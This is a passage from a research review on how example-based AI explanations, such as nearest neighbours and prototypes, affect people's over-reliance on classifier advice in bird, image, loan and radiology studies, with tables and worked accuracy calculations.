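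| What participants saw | First accuracy | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Prediction and feature-based explanation | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Prediction and examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Prediction and both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

When the model contradicted a correct first answer, people who saw only its prediction abandoned their answer about one time in nine. That rose to about one in five with examples, and to more than one in four with examples and shading. People shown examples also switched more often when the model was right (a higher RAIR). These two differences nearly cancelled out, so accuracy rose by about seven points whether people saw only the prediction or also saw examples.

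The fall in RSR is less certain than the table suggests. It is statistically significant when the two groups that saw examples are pooled. Their RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points lower than the prediction-only group's (95% confidence interval), so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The group that saw both explanations had the lowest RSR, which lowers the pooled figure. Casolin and colleagues also chose their comparisons after collecting the data. The rise in RAIR is significant compared with feature-based explanations and with the two groups without examples pooled, but the analysis does not establish a rise over the prediction-only group.

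Each person saw only five photographs with wrong advice, and RSR is undefined for anyone whose first answer was wrong on all five, because they had no correct answers to keep. Casolin and colleagues set such scores to 50%. If a tenth of a group had undefined scores and everyone else kept 90% of their correct answers, the group's average would be 86%. A group with more such people would therefore appear to over-rely more, even if it didn't. The same rule pulls a group's average RAIR towards 50% when some members' first answers were right on all seven of the other photographs.

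The differences between explanation styles appeared only among participants whose first answers were at least as accurate as the model's, and even there the evidence was weak. If the pattern is real, examples most harmed the people best able to catch the model's mistakes.

### How accurate must the model be for the trade to pay?

If examples make people accept more advice of both kinds, their effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the advice is right. Let $p$ be the share of cases on which the model is right and $a$ the reviewer's accuracy alone. The model's advice then changes the reviewer's accuracy by

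$$\Delta = p\,(1-a)\,\text{RAIR} \;-\; (1-p)\,a\,(1-\text{RSR}).$$

The part before the minus sign is the wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and the part after it is the correct answers that the reviewer abandons. With $a = 60\%$ and the rates from the bird experiment,

$$\Delta_{\text{prediction only}} = 0.164\,p - 0.067\,(1-p)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{examples}} = 0.196\,p - 0.124\,(1-p)$$

Accuracy is the same with examples as with the bare prediction when $p$, the share of cases the model gets right, is about 64%. Examples raise accuracy if the model is right more often than that, and lower it if the model is right less often.

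Suppose reviewers check 1,000 cases with a model that is right on 900. Alone, they would get 600 right. When they see only the model's prediction, they correct 148 of their wrong answers and abandon 7 right ones, for a total of 741. When they also see examples, they correct 176 and abandon 12, for a total of 764. The examples therefore add 23 correct answers, but they also nearly double the number of correct answers that reviewers abandon because of wrong advice. Whether the examples are worth showing depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If abandoning a correct answer is three times as bad as failing to correct a wrong one, the model has to be right about 84% of the time before adding examples is better than showing the prediction alone.

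The reviewer's skill also matters because skilled reviewers have more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time alone would need a model that is right about 83% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time would need a model that is right about 92% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the rates from the bird experiment carry over to other models and tasks. They may not, because people who discover that a model is nearly always right will probably follow it more, with or without examples. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on the cases the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong, but people and models usually find some of the same cases hard. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants working alone were right on 70% of the cases that the model got right and 44% of those it got wrong. Putting those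 two figures into the formula still gives a break-even point of about 64%, because reviewers then make fewer errors for examples to correct when the model is right, and give fewer correct answers for examples to spoil when it is wrong.

The most doubtful assumption is that the differences between the groups are real and as large as measured. The bird experiment can't rule out that examples lead people to switch to correct answers no more often than the prediction alone does. If so, examples lower accuracy for any model that makes mistakes.

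### Why the two experiments may disagree

The only comparison both experiments made is between examples and feature-based explanations. Chen and colleagues published counts that, combined across the two tasks, are enough to calculate rough versions of RAIR and RSR.

| Task | Explanation | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes and biographies | Feature-based | 71% | 42% |
| Incomes and biographies | Examples with labels and predictions | 62% | 63% |
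| Birds | Feature-based | 33% | 84% |
| Birds | Examples without labels | 49% | 79% |

The pattern is suggestive, although each figure for incomes and biographies is based on only 31 to 42 decisions. People switched to the model's answer less often with labelled examples than with feature-based explanations, whether the model was right or wrong. In the bird task, people shown unlabelled examples switched more often than those shown feature-based explanations when the model was right, and perhaps slightly more often when it was wrong, though the difference in RSR between the two groups was not significant.

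The levels are not comparable across tasks, so they don't show that people resisted wrong advice better in the bird experiment. Chen and colleagues collected the first answers in a separate stage, and participants often did not recognise the cases when they saw them again or remember their earlier answers, so some would have changed their answers even without AI. The bird experiment asked for the second answer moments after the first, which makes it easier to stick to the first.

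The labels are the most likely reason for the different patterns. A participant who sees that the model called two similar people low earners when both were high earners has a good reason to doubt its prediction. Participants in the bird experiment could not find out whether the model had been wrong about the neighbours. They could compare the neighbours with the current photograph and the reference pictures, but on 10 of the 12 photographs both neighbours belonged to the species that the model had suggested. These 10 included four of the five photographs on which the model was wrong, so most wrong suggestions came with two pictures of the wrong species.

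How the software found the neighbours may have contributed to this. Casolin and colleagues searched with the bird classifier's internal vectors, so an error in a vector could affect both the prediction and the choice of neighbours. Chen and colleagues measured distance using each person's recorded attributes or the words in each biography. The random forest used the same inputs, but the search did not depend on how the forest processed them, so a similar case was more likely to contradict the prediction.

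The participants were also in very different situations. Chen and colleagues paid 35 dollars for a session of about 45 minutes, on a video call with a moderator who asked people to keep talking. Casolin and colleagues recruited 95 people from a crowdsourcing site for 1.20 dollars plus 5 cents for each correct final answer, and most of their other participants were psychology students taking part for course credit. Without a moderator, people may hardly look at an explanation. In the online study reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised at how little time participants often spent on the explanations. Chen and colleagues warn that some of their effects may disappear when people are not thinking aloud. But attention can't fully explain the results, since Chen and colleagues' attentive participants still over-relied on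 the model when they saw bar charts and highlighted words.

Participants' knowledge may also explain the difference in results. Most adults have some idea of what a truck driver earns or how a professor's biography reads, but few can tell similar species of bird apart. Also, 42% of the participants in the smaller experiment described themselves as experts in machine learning, and they may have understood more quickly what it means when a model is wrong about a neighbour. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of participants' backgrounds, but with 26 people they could have detected only a large one.

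Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so choosing between them is still a matter of judgment. A clean test would show every participant the same neighbours and show half of them the true labels as well.

### Other comparisons of examples with other explanations

A much larger pair of experiments found little benefit from examples. Wang and Yin (*Are Explanations Helpful?*, 2021) asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce and fir were the main trees in an area of forest. Each person made 32 decisions, answering before and after seeing the model's prediction. One group saw no explanation. Each of the other groups saw one of four types: each feature's general importance, each feature's contribution to the prediction at hand, nearest neighbours, or counterfactuals.

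According to Casolin and colleagues' summary of the results, feature contributions helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, but examples did not. The advantage of feature contributions depended on the task. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. The extended version of the work, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports that on tasks people knew little about, many of the explanations met none of its three criteria: helping people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it to the right degree.

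Chen and colleagues think their results differ from Wang and Yin's because the two studies chose examples differently. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had predicted correctly, so participants never saw it make a mistake on a similar case. Every prediction, right or wrong, came with one example from the predicted class and one from another class, so participants could not use the mix of labels to spot errors. They could only judge by how closely the examples resembled the current case, and an example that has to come from a particular class may not resemble it very closely.

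Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, modelled their examples on those of Chen and colleagues but changed two important details. They showed three neighbours with the model's predictions but no true labels, and they included a prediction-only group, which also saw the model's confidence and overall accuracy. The study also had a group with no AI and groups with four styles of explanation. The 288 participants decided whether to approve eight loan applications, three of which the model got wrong.

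Counterfactuals, which showed altered versions of the application that would have changed the model's decision, raised accuracy and increased reliance when the model was right. Cau and Spano report no comparable gain for nearest neighbours. They had worried that people would find it tiring to compare three rows of figures and would go with the majority of the neighbours' predictions, which is evidence only about the model if the true labels are missing.

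High model confidence also increased reliance in this experiment, and it seems to be a bad combination with examples. Cau and Spano describe an earlier study by Cau and colleagues (2023) in which people made stock-trading decisions. When the model was wrong but reported high confidence, people over-relied more with examples than with feature-based explanations or rules. This is one of the few results on tabular data that directly concern over-reliance, and it is consistent with the bird experiment.

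Examples did better in a task with pictures of mushrooms. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had 501 people decide whether to rely on a model's classification while picking mushrooms, where a real mistake could be fatal. Participants saw heatmaps, nearest-neighbour examples, or descriptions of the visual concepts the network had detected. The nearest neighbours improved decisions the most, although the effects varied from one mushroom to another. All the explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one. Casolin and colleagues, summarising a 2022 report by Humer's group, say that examples helped only with identifying wrong advice, the reverse of what they found in their own bird experiment. So the lack of benefit in the bird experiment does not hold for pictures in general. Its participants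 may have found the birds too hard to tell apart.

Du and colleagues (2022) compared feature-contribution and example-based explanations in a clinical decision-support system. According to Casolin and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in how often people accepted the system's recommendations. This is a less direct measure of over-reliance because it counts acceptance of right and wrong recommendations together.

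In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared examples with rules that state the exact point at which the system's advice changes. People who saw the rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided the advice, but neither kind of explanation taught people to predict what the system would do. The researchers also remark that a rule does little to convince people that the advice is correct, whereas an example refers to a past situation in which the advice turned out to be true or false. This is an argument for using examples if the past situations include failures, but a reason to expect over-reliance if they include only successes.

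### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and Chen and colleagues' experiment needs repeating with a larger sample. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tried using language models as participants instead. They rebuilt the income and biography tasks and gave them to 14 models from several developers. Each model received five solved cases as practice, then answered 26 blocks of 16 cases, once without advice, once with the prediction and a feature-based explanation, and once with the prediction and two nearest neighbours.

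Kenny and colleagues then checked whether the three conditions had the same order of accuracy for the language models as for people. On the income task, people had been most accurate with examples, less accurate alone and least accurate with feature-based explanations. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and −1 for the reverse. It was positive for all 14 models, and for eight of them the 95% interval was entirely above zero.

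This test is lenient because there are only three conditions. Half of all possible orders correlate positively with the human order, and an order that swaps two neighbouring conditions still scores 0.5. Nine of the 14 models scored 0.5, and four matched the human order exactly. On the biographies, the language models were so accurate without advice that explanations could make little difference, and Kenny and colleagues moved that task to an appendix.

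Even perfect agreement between the language models and the 26 participants would not confirm the original finding about people. The models were judged against the participants' ranking of the conditions, so if that ranking was misleading by chance, a model that matched it would have reproduced the error. Running a model many times shows how much its answers vary, but Kenny and colleagues point out that this does not reproduce the differences between people. People differ in expertise and in whether they read the examples, and these differences may be what separates the two human experiments. The comparison also ranked the conditions by overall accuracy and again had no prediction-only arm, so it could not have detected extra over-reliance caused by examples in language models either. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which explanations to test on people, and do not expect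 it to replace user testing.

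## Can people use similar images to reject a wrong image classification?

In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, people had to name the species themselves, which is hard for anyone who doesn't know birds. The task is easier in an accept-or-reject experiment, where people see an image, a classifier's label and perhaps an explanation, then say whether the label is right. This design measures error detection directly, because rejecting a wrong label means catching an error, while accepting it is over-reliance.

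In most of these experiments, plain similar images made people accept both right and wrong labels more often. The evidence that they helped people catch mistakes was clearest for familiar objects when the classifier's confidence was low.

### What a yes-or-no answer measures

As in the judge-advisor design, overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Someone who accepts every label from a classifier that is right on 80% of images scores 80% without catching any mistakes. A careful reviewer who accepts 85% of the right labels and rejects 60% of the wrong ones also scores 80%. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy separately for right and wrong labels.

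Even a higher rejection rate for wrong labels doesn't prove that an explanation helped, because people can achieve it by becoming more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates a person's willingness to say "yes" from their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones. It measures the ability as

$$d' = z(\text{share of right labels accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong labels accepted}),$$

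where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(84\%)\approx 1$. Someone who accepts right and wrong labels equally often has a $d'$ of 0, and the careful reviewer has a $d'$ of 1.3. The values of $d'$ below are rough, because they come from published rates that pool many people's answers.

The design has a cost: without a first answer, researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR.

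### Everyday objects and dog breeds

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 161 people on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and 159 people on dog breeds. The labels came from ResNet-34, a classifier that is right on about 73% of ImageNet. Each person made 30 decisions. A third of the images had right labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third had wrong ones because the researchers altered the pixels slightly to fool the classifier. So two-thirds of the labels were wrong, or half if we exclude the altered images.

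All participants saw the classifier's confidence score. One group saw only the score, while others also saw a heatmap or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Because these training images all came from the predicted class, they could reveal a mistake only by looking unlike the image being classified. The table gives the results for the unaltered images.

| Shown with the label | Objects: right labels accepted | Objects: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
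|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM heatmap | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Score and nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On everyday objects, people who saw similar images were slightly better at both accepting correct labels and rejecting wrong ones. Their $d'$, which measures how well they told correct labels from wrong ones, was 1.6, compared with 1.3 for people who didn't see similar images. But each group made only about 300 decisions on wrong labels, so the gain of 2.5 percentage points in rejecting them could easily be chance.

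For dog images, people accepted 67% of the wrong labels when they saw neighbours, compared with 58% when they saw only the confidence score. They could barely tell right labels from wrong ones in either case ($d'$ was 0.4 and 0.5). The pattern was similar for altered dog photographs, where the published averages imply that people rejected about 68% of the labels without neighbours and 58% with them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and lay people could not tell the two apart.

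At the error rate a user would normally meet, neighbours improved people's overall accuracy even though they made people worse at catching errors. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered images to match the original dataset, where most labels are right. Accuracy on dogs was then highest with neighbours, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier is confident enough. People who saw only the confidence score did worse than that rule. The neighbours' advantage came largely from correct labels with high confidence scores, which people accepted 97% of the time with neighbours and 87% without.

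Before each question, every participant, including those in the comparison group, read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three typical photographs of it. The experiment therefore tests what the nearest images add for someone who has already seen typical ones, and it may understate the effect of showing any examples at all.

### Marking the parts that match

In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers tested whether people need help seeing *where* two images match (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*). They built classifiers that decide by looking up similar images, so Dodge's complaint about unsound explanations does not apply. The plain version finds the 20 nearest training images and predicts their most common class. CHM-Corr takes the 50 nearest images, divides each into patches,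 and ranks them again by how well their five best-matching patches agree with the new image. The explanation shows at most five neighbours from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches.

The researchers analysed data from 354 people on ImageNet and 355 on birds, about 60 for each type of explanation. Each person judged 30 labels, drawn from pools in which half were wrong. The table gives the main results for birds. Rates the researchers didn't publish are calculated from their published overall accuracy and acceptance rate.

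| Shown with the bird label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (ResNet-50) | 90% | 41% | 65.5% | 1.1 |
| Plain neighbours | 96% | 33% | 64.8% | 1.4 |
| CHM-Corr's neighbours without boxes | 93% | 39% | 65.7% | 1.2 |
| CHM-Corr's neighbours with boxes | 86% | 53% | 69.7% | 1.2 |

People accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels when they saw plain neighbours, but fewer than half when they saw neighbours with boxes. In one case, both classifiers mistook a bird of the genus *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw the boxes rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that plain neighbours mislead people because they resemble the whole image and one another, while the boxed neighbours are more varied. Some boxes also cover background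 or uninformative patches, which may make people doubt the classifier.

The boxes seem to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. People rejected more of the right labels as well as more of the wrong ones, so $d'$ was the same with and without boxes. Being more suspicious helps when half the labels are wrong. But CHM-Corr is right on 83.3% of bird photographs in the full test set, and at that rate the same people would be right 80.5% of the time with boxes and 83.6% without them. If they accepted every label, they would be right 83.3% of the time. The boxes would still be worth having if missing a wrong label were much worse than rejecting a right one.

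On everyday objects, people rejected about 71% of wrong labels without an explanation, 56% with plain neighbours and 60% with CHM-Corr's boxes. The neighbours may not have caused the lower rates, because each classifier made its own mistakes on its own set of images. A nearest-neighbour classifier errs when the wrong class looks similar, so its mistakes may be harder to spot with or without an explanation. The 2021 experiment is the fairer test of neighbours against no explanation, because every group judged the same classifier's labels.

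### Prototype networks and HIVE

A prototype network uses examples to make the prediction itself. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, whose prototypes are small patches of training images that represent typical parts of a class. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the network classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical clay-colored sparrow.

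To classify a new image, the network turns each patch of it into a vector. It compares every patch vector $u$ with every learned prototype $p_j$ and keeps the smallest distance. A function $s$ converts that distance into a similarity score, which is higher when the distance is smaller. The network then multiplies the scores by learned weights $w_{cj}$ and adds them up for each class $c$:

$$\text{score}_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\; s\!\left(\min_{u}\lVert u-p_j\rVert^2\right)$$

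The model predicts the class with the highest score. The version for 200 bird species has ten prototypes per species. The explanation shows the matched patches side by side, so a reviewer can object that, for example, two heads don't look alike. A related model, ProtoTree, arranges the comparisons as a decision tree that checks at each step whether a particular part is present.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested both networks and two kinds of heatmap, with 50 people for each combination of explanation and task. In its agreement task, people saw one bird photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, then said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The study hid the species name so that people would have to use the explanation. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) adapted this task to newer classifiers in a pilot with 33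 people, who each judged three predictions per type of explanation.

| Year | Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| 2021 | BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| 2021 | ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| 2021 | ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| 2026 | Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 72.1% | 42.9% |
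| 2026 | PDiscoFormer (heatmap with parts) | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| 2026 | ProtoViT (prototypes) | 65.4% | 56.0% |
| 2026 | IsoPartFormer (parts matched to an example) | 66.0% | 59.2% |

In both 2021 and 2026, people believed between 54% and 63% of wrong predictions when the explanation used examples. The results for Grad-CAM changed much more, from the worst of four in 2021 to the best of four in 2026. These results are a poor basis for ranking heatmaps against examples, because the pilot had only about 50 wrong predictions per explanation and the photographs and networks differed between the two years.

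Kim and colleagues attribute the high belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, and conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. The data don't establish that explanations create trust, because neither experiment had a group without explanations. With the species name hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. People may lean towards "yes" whenever they are asked whether a model is right. The results do show that the explanations did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Even for ProtoPNet, the best of the four in 2021 on wrong predictions, people's accuracy on those predictions was no different from chance.

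People did somewhat better when they could compare alternatives. In another task, Kim and colleagues showed people explanations for four possible species at once and asked which species was correct. When ProtoPNet's prediction was right, people chose it 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With ProtoTree, the figure was 33.8%. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports less over-reliance when people see neighbours from several probable classes.

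The results may be poor partly because networks measure similarity differently from people. People's ratings of how well a patch matched its prototype barely correlated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's. The network may also not have used the highlighted patch. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over the parts that several newer networks had highlighted, the networks still assigned those parts 75% to 95% of the original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image.

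The test may also have been unfair to prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores and asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because few users, they reasoned, would work through a full ProtoPNet explanation, which contains ten prototypes with source images, heatmaps, scores and weights.

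### Do similar images help people predict a classifier's failures?

People who know when a classifier tends to fail can be more careful in those cases. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won’t You See My Neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would call a photograph baseball-related. They answered in three blocks of 20 photographs, with feedback after each one. The classifier was wrong on six photographs in every block. From the second block on, one group also saw the four nearest neighbours of each photograph, while the control group continued without them.

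In the last block, people who saw neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 classifications correctly, and the control group predicted 12.8. The improvement is statistically significant, but someone who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 14. People did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's output.

The neighbours also affected how people judged the photographs themselves. Participants had to say whether each one was really about baseball, an easy question that the control group got right about 98% of the time. The other group's accuracy fell from 98.9% before the neighbours appeared to 92.4% and 93.4% in the two blocks with them. There was no model prediction on the screen to over-rely on, so the neighbours alone seem to have misled some people, much as remembered cases can sway a doctor. Some people may also have mixed up the two questions.

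### Does the difficulty of the images explain the differences?

Difficulty explains part of the pattern. In their 2021 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues grouped wrong labels by the classifier's confidence in them. The table shows how often people rejected these labels, with each figure based on about 100 decisions.

| Classifier's confidence in the wrong label | Objects: score only | Objects: with neighbours | Dogs: score only | Dogs: with neighbours |
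|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 67.0% | 56.0% |
| 40% to 60% | 59.2% | 55.0% | 32.8% | 24.6% |
| 80% or more | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25.9% | 18.8% |

Neighbours clearly helped only with everyday objects that the classifier had labelled with low confidence. In one example, it labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. With dogs, neighbours lowered the rejection rate at every level of confidence. Familiarity with the subject seems to matter more than the classifier's confidence, because people can use a mismatch only if they notice it and know that it suggests a wrong label.

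Some apparent over-reliance on the model's classifications of objects may not be human error. Among the medium-confidence photographs misjudged by people who were shown similar images, about 63% had a debatable official label.

People can sometimes recognise wrong classifications even when the material is unfamiliar, though. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 English speakers 36 handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Half of the classifications were wrong. One group saw the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class, and the other saw three examples chosen to look typical of that class. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the correctness of wrong classifications at 2.83 with nearest neighbours and 2.49 with typical examples. Both groups rated correct classifications at about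 4.3. The typical examples were less similar to the digit being classified, which made a wrong classification easier to see. A misplaced stroke may also be easier for non-experts to notice than the difference between two terriers. The experiment had no group without examples.

Newer classifiers probably make wrong classifications harder for people to reject. Tomczyk and colleagues report 91.8% accuracy on the bird photographs, compared with 85.8% for the ResNet-50 in the 2022 experiment. The remaining mistakes are likely to involve the most similar species, where lay people are least likely to notice an error. The older experiments are still evidence about how people respond to a convincing picture beside a wrong label.

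### Can lay participants stand in for professionals?

A radiologist knows which differences between scans matter, so a lay person judging dog breeds is a poor substitute. A lay person judging everyday objects may be a better comparison, because almost everyone is an expert on those. In the 2021 experiment, showing people similar images did no measurable harm when they judged everyday objects, and may have helped. But professionals also see cases at the limits of their knowledge, where they may behave more like the people judging dogs.

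These experiments provide little evidence on expertise. People who said they already knew a dog breed were no more accurate with neighbours (56.4%) than people who did not (57.8%), but someone can recognise a breed's name without being able to distinguish it from similar breeds. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time and the five who saw heatmaps 68.0%, but their expertise was in the explanations rather than the subjects of the photographs.

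The working conditions differ too. At least half of the labels in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues were wrong, and a reviewer who sees one wrong label in twenty will probably accept a larger share of the wrong ones. Participants also had to pass easy test questions before their answers counted, so they were likely more attentive than an average online sample. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal test would use domain experts in a real setting.

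Such tests are rare for prototypes in medicine. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, found only two studies that tried the explanations on people, and only one was a reader study with clinicians. In that study, by Nicolson and colleagues, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw a prototype network's predictions, and adding the explanations did not significantly reduce it further. We can't tell from the average error whether the clinicians noticed the network's worst estimates or followed them.

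## How do similar cases affect physicians reading radiology images?

Radiologists often follow wrong advice even when no similar case supports it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. They saw a suggested category beside each image, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestion was right on the 10 training images and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

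| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of a bare prediction, because the interface also displayed a heatmap, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The advice also may not account for the whole drop. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledge they had no comparison with reading without AI, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 images anyway.

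*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include that comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called them unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI and 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from 30 readings.

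False reassurance from AI can also do harm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancer in these cases. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

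Explanations that highlight parts of the image don't reliably prevent over-trust. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) tested heatmaps, bounding boxes, written reports, chatbots and combinations with 33 participants, most of them physicians. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the methods. Participants liked a bounding box with a written report best, but even with that combination, 32% of the diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false. The study did not test example-based explanations.

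### A typical case or a box around the finding

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared examples and bounding boxes as explanations for diagnostic advice. They recruited 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians in the US, three-quarters of them residents. Each participant diagnosed eight chest radiographs with help from "ChestAId", which the researchers described as a deep-learning tool about as accurate as an expert. Radiologists had actually written its advice. For each participant, two randomly chosen cases came with a wrong diagnosis.

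Participants read a short patient history and examined the radiograph before they saw the advice. They could then accept the suggested text, edit it, or discard it and write their own diagnosis. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a prototype, which was a radiograph of another patient with the suggested diagnosis, and a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Because the prototype always matched the advice, it showed the wrong disease whenever the advice was wrong.

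| | Bounding box | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time on the advice when it was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on the advice when it was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was wrong, about three in four diagnoses were wrong, whether physicians saw prototypes or boxes. The experiment detected no difference between the two explanations, but it could easily have missed one. If we treat every reading as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 6 percentage points worse with prototypes to 11 points better. Physicians did better with prototypes on four of the eight radiographs and with boxes on the other four.

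When the advice was right, physicians were correct more often with boxes than with prototypes on seven of the eight radiographs. The gap was widest for a rib fracture (64% correct with boxes, 46% with prototypes) and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach bulges into the chest (97% and 80%). Without these two cases, the overall gap shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.7. Unlike a picture of another patient's broken rib, a box shows the physician where to look for the fracture. Part of the advantage of boxes may therefore come from helping physicians find the abnormality and have little to do with trust.

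The rib fracture also shows why physicians' accuracy after wrong advice is hard to interpret. When the AI suggested a lung nodule instead, only 2 of the 31 physicians who saw a prototype diagnosed the fracture. But even when the AI suggested the right diagnosis, fewer than half of the prototype group gave it, so many of the 29 who missed the fracture after wrong advice might have missed it without any advice. By contrast, 14 of 24 physicians correctly diagnosed a pneumonia that the AI had called congestion, despite seeing a typical picture of congestion.

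The AI's stated confidence affected radiologists and non-radiologists differently. When its advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists more than prototypes did only if confidence was high, and helped radiologists more only if confidence was low. Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were sceptical of prototypes shown with low confidence. But the researchers also paired high confidence with tighter boxes and more classic prototypes, so the result could be due to the stated confidence, the explanations' appearance or both.

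We can't tell from this experiment whether prototypes increase over-reliance, because no group saw the advice without an explanation. We also don't know how many correct judgments participants abandoned, because every group received advice and no one recorded a diagnosis before seeing it. Each participant saw only two cases with wrong advice, and the researchers warn that the comparison may therefore have lacked statistical power.

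Three radiologists also chose the prototypes by hand to imitate a high-performing system. Software would sometimes choose a poor match, which could warn the reader that something was wrong. It could also choose a more persuasive match than the radiologists did, if the same error led to both the diagnosis and the choice of example. That could not happen here because experts made up the wrong diagnoses.

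### Is fast agreement a sign of trust?

Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", which they describe roughly as "reliance without verification". They took how closely a physician's final diagnosis aligned with the advice, as a percentage, and divided it by the number of seconds the physician spent considering the advice. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick disagreement gives a large negative score, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero.

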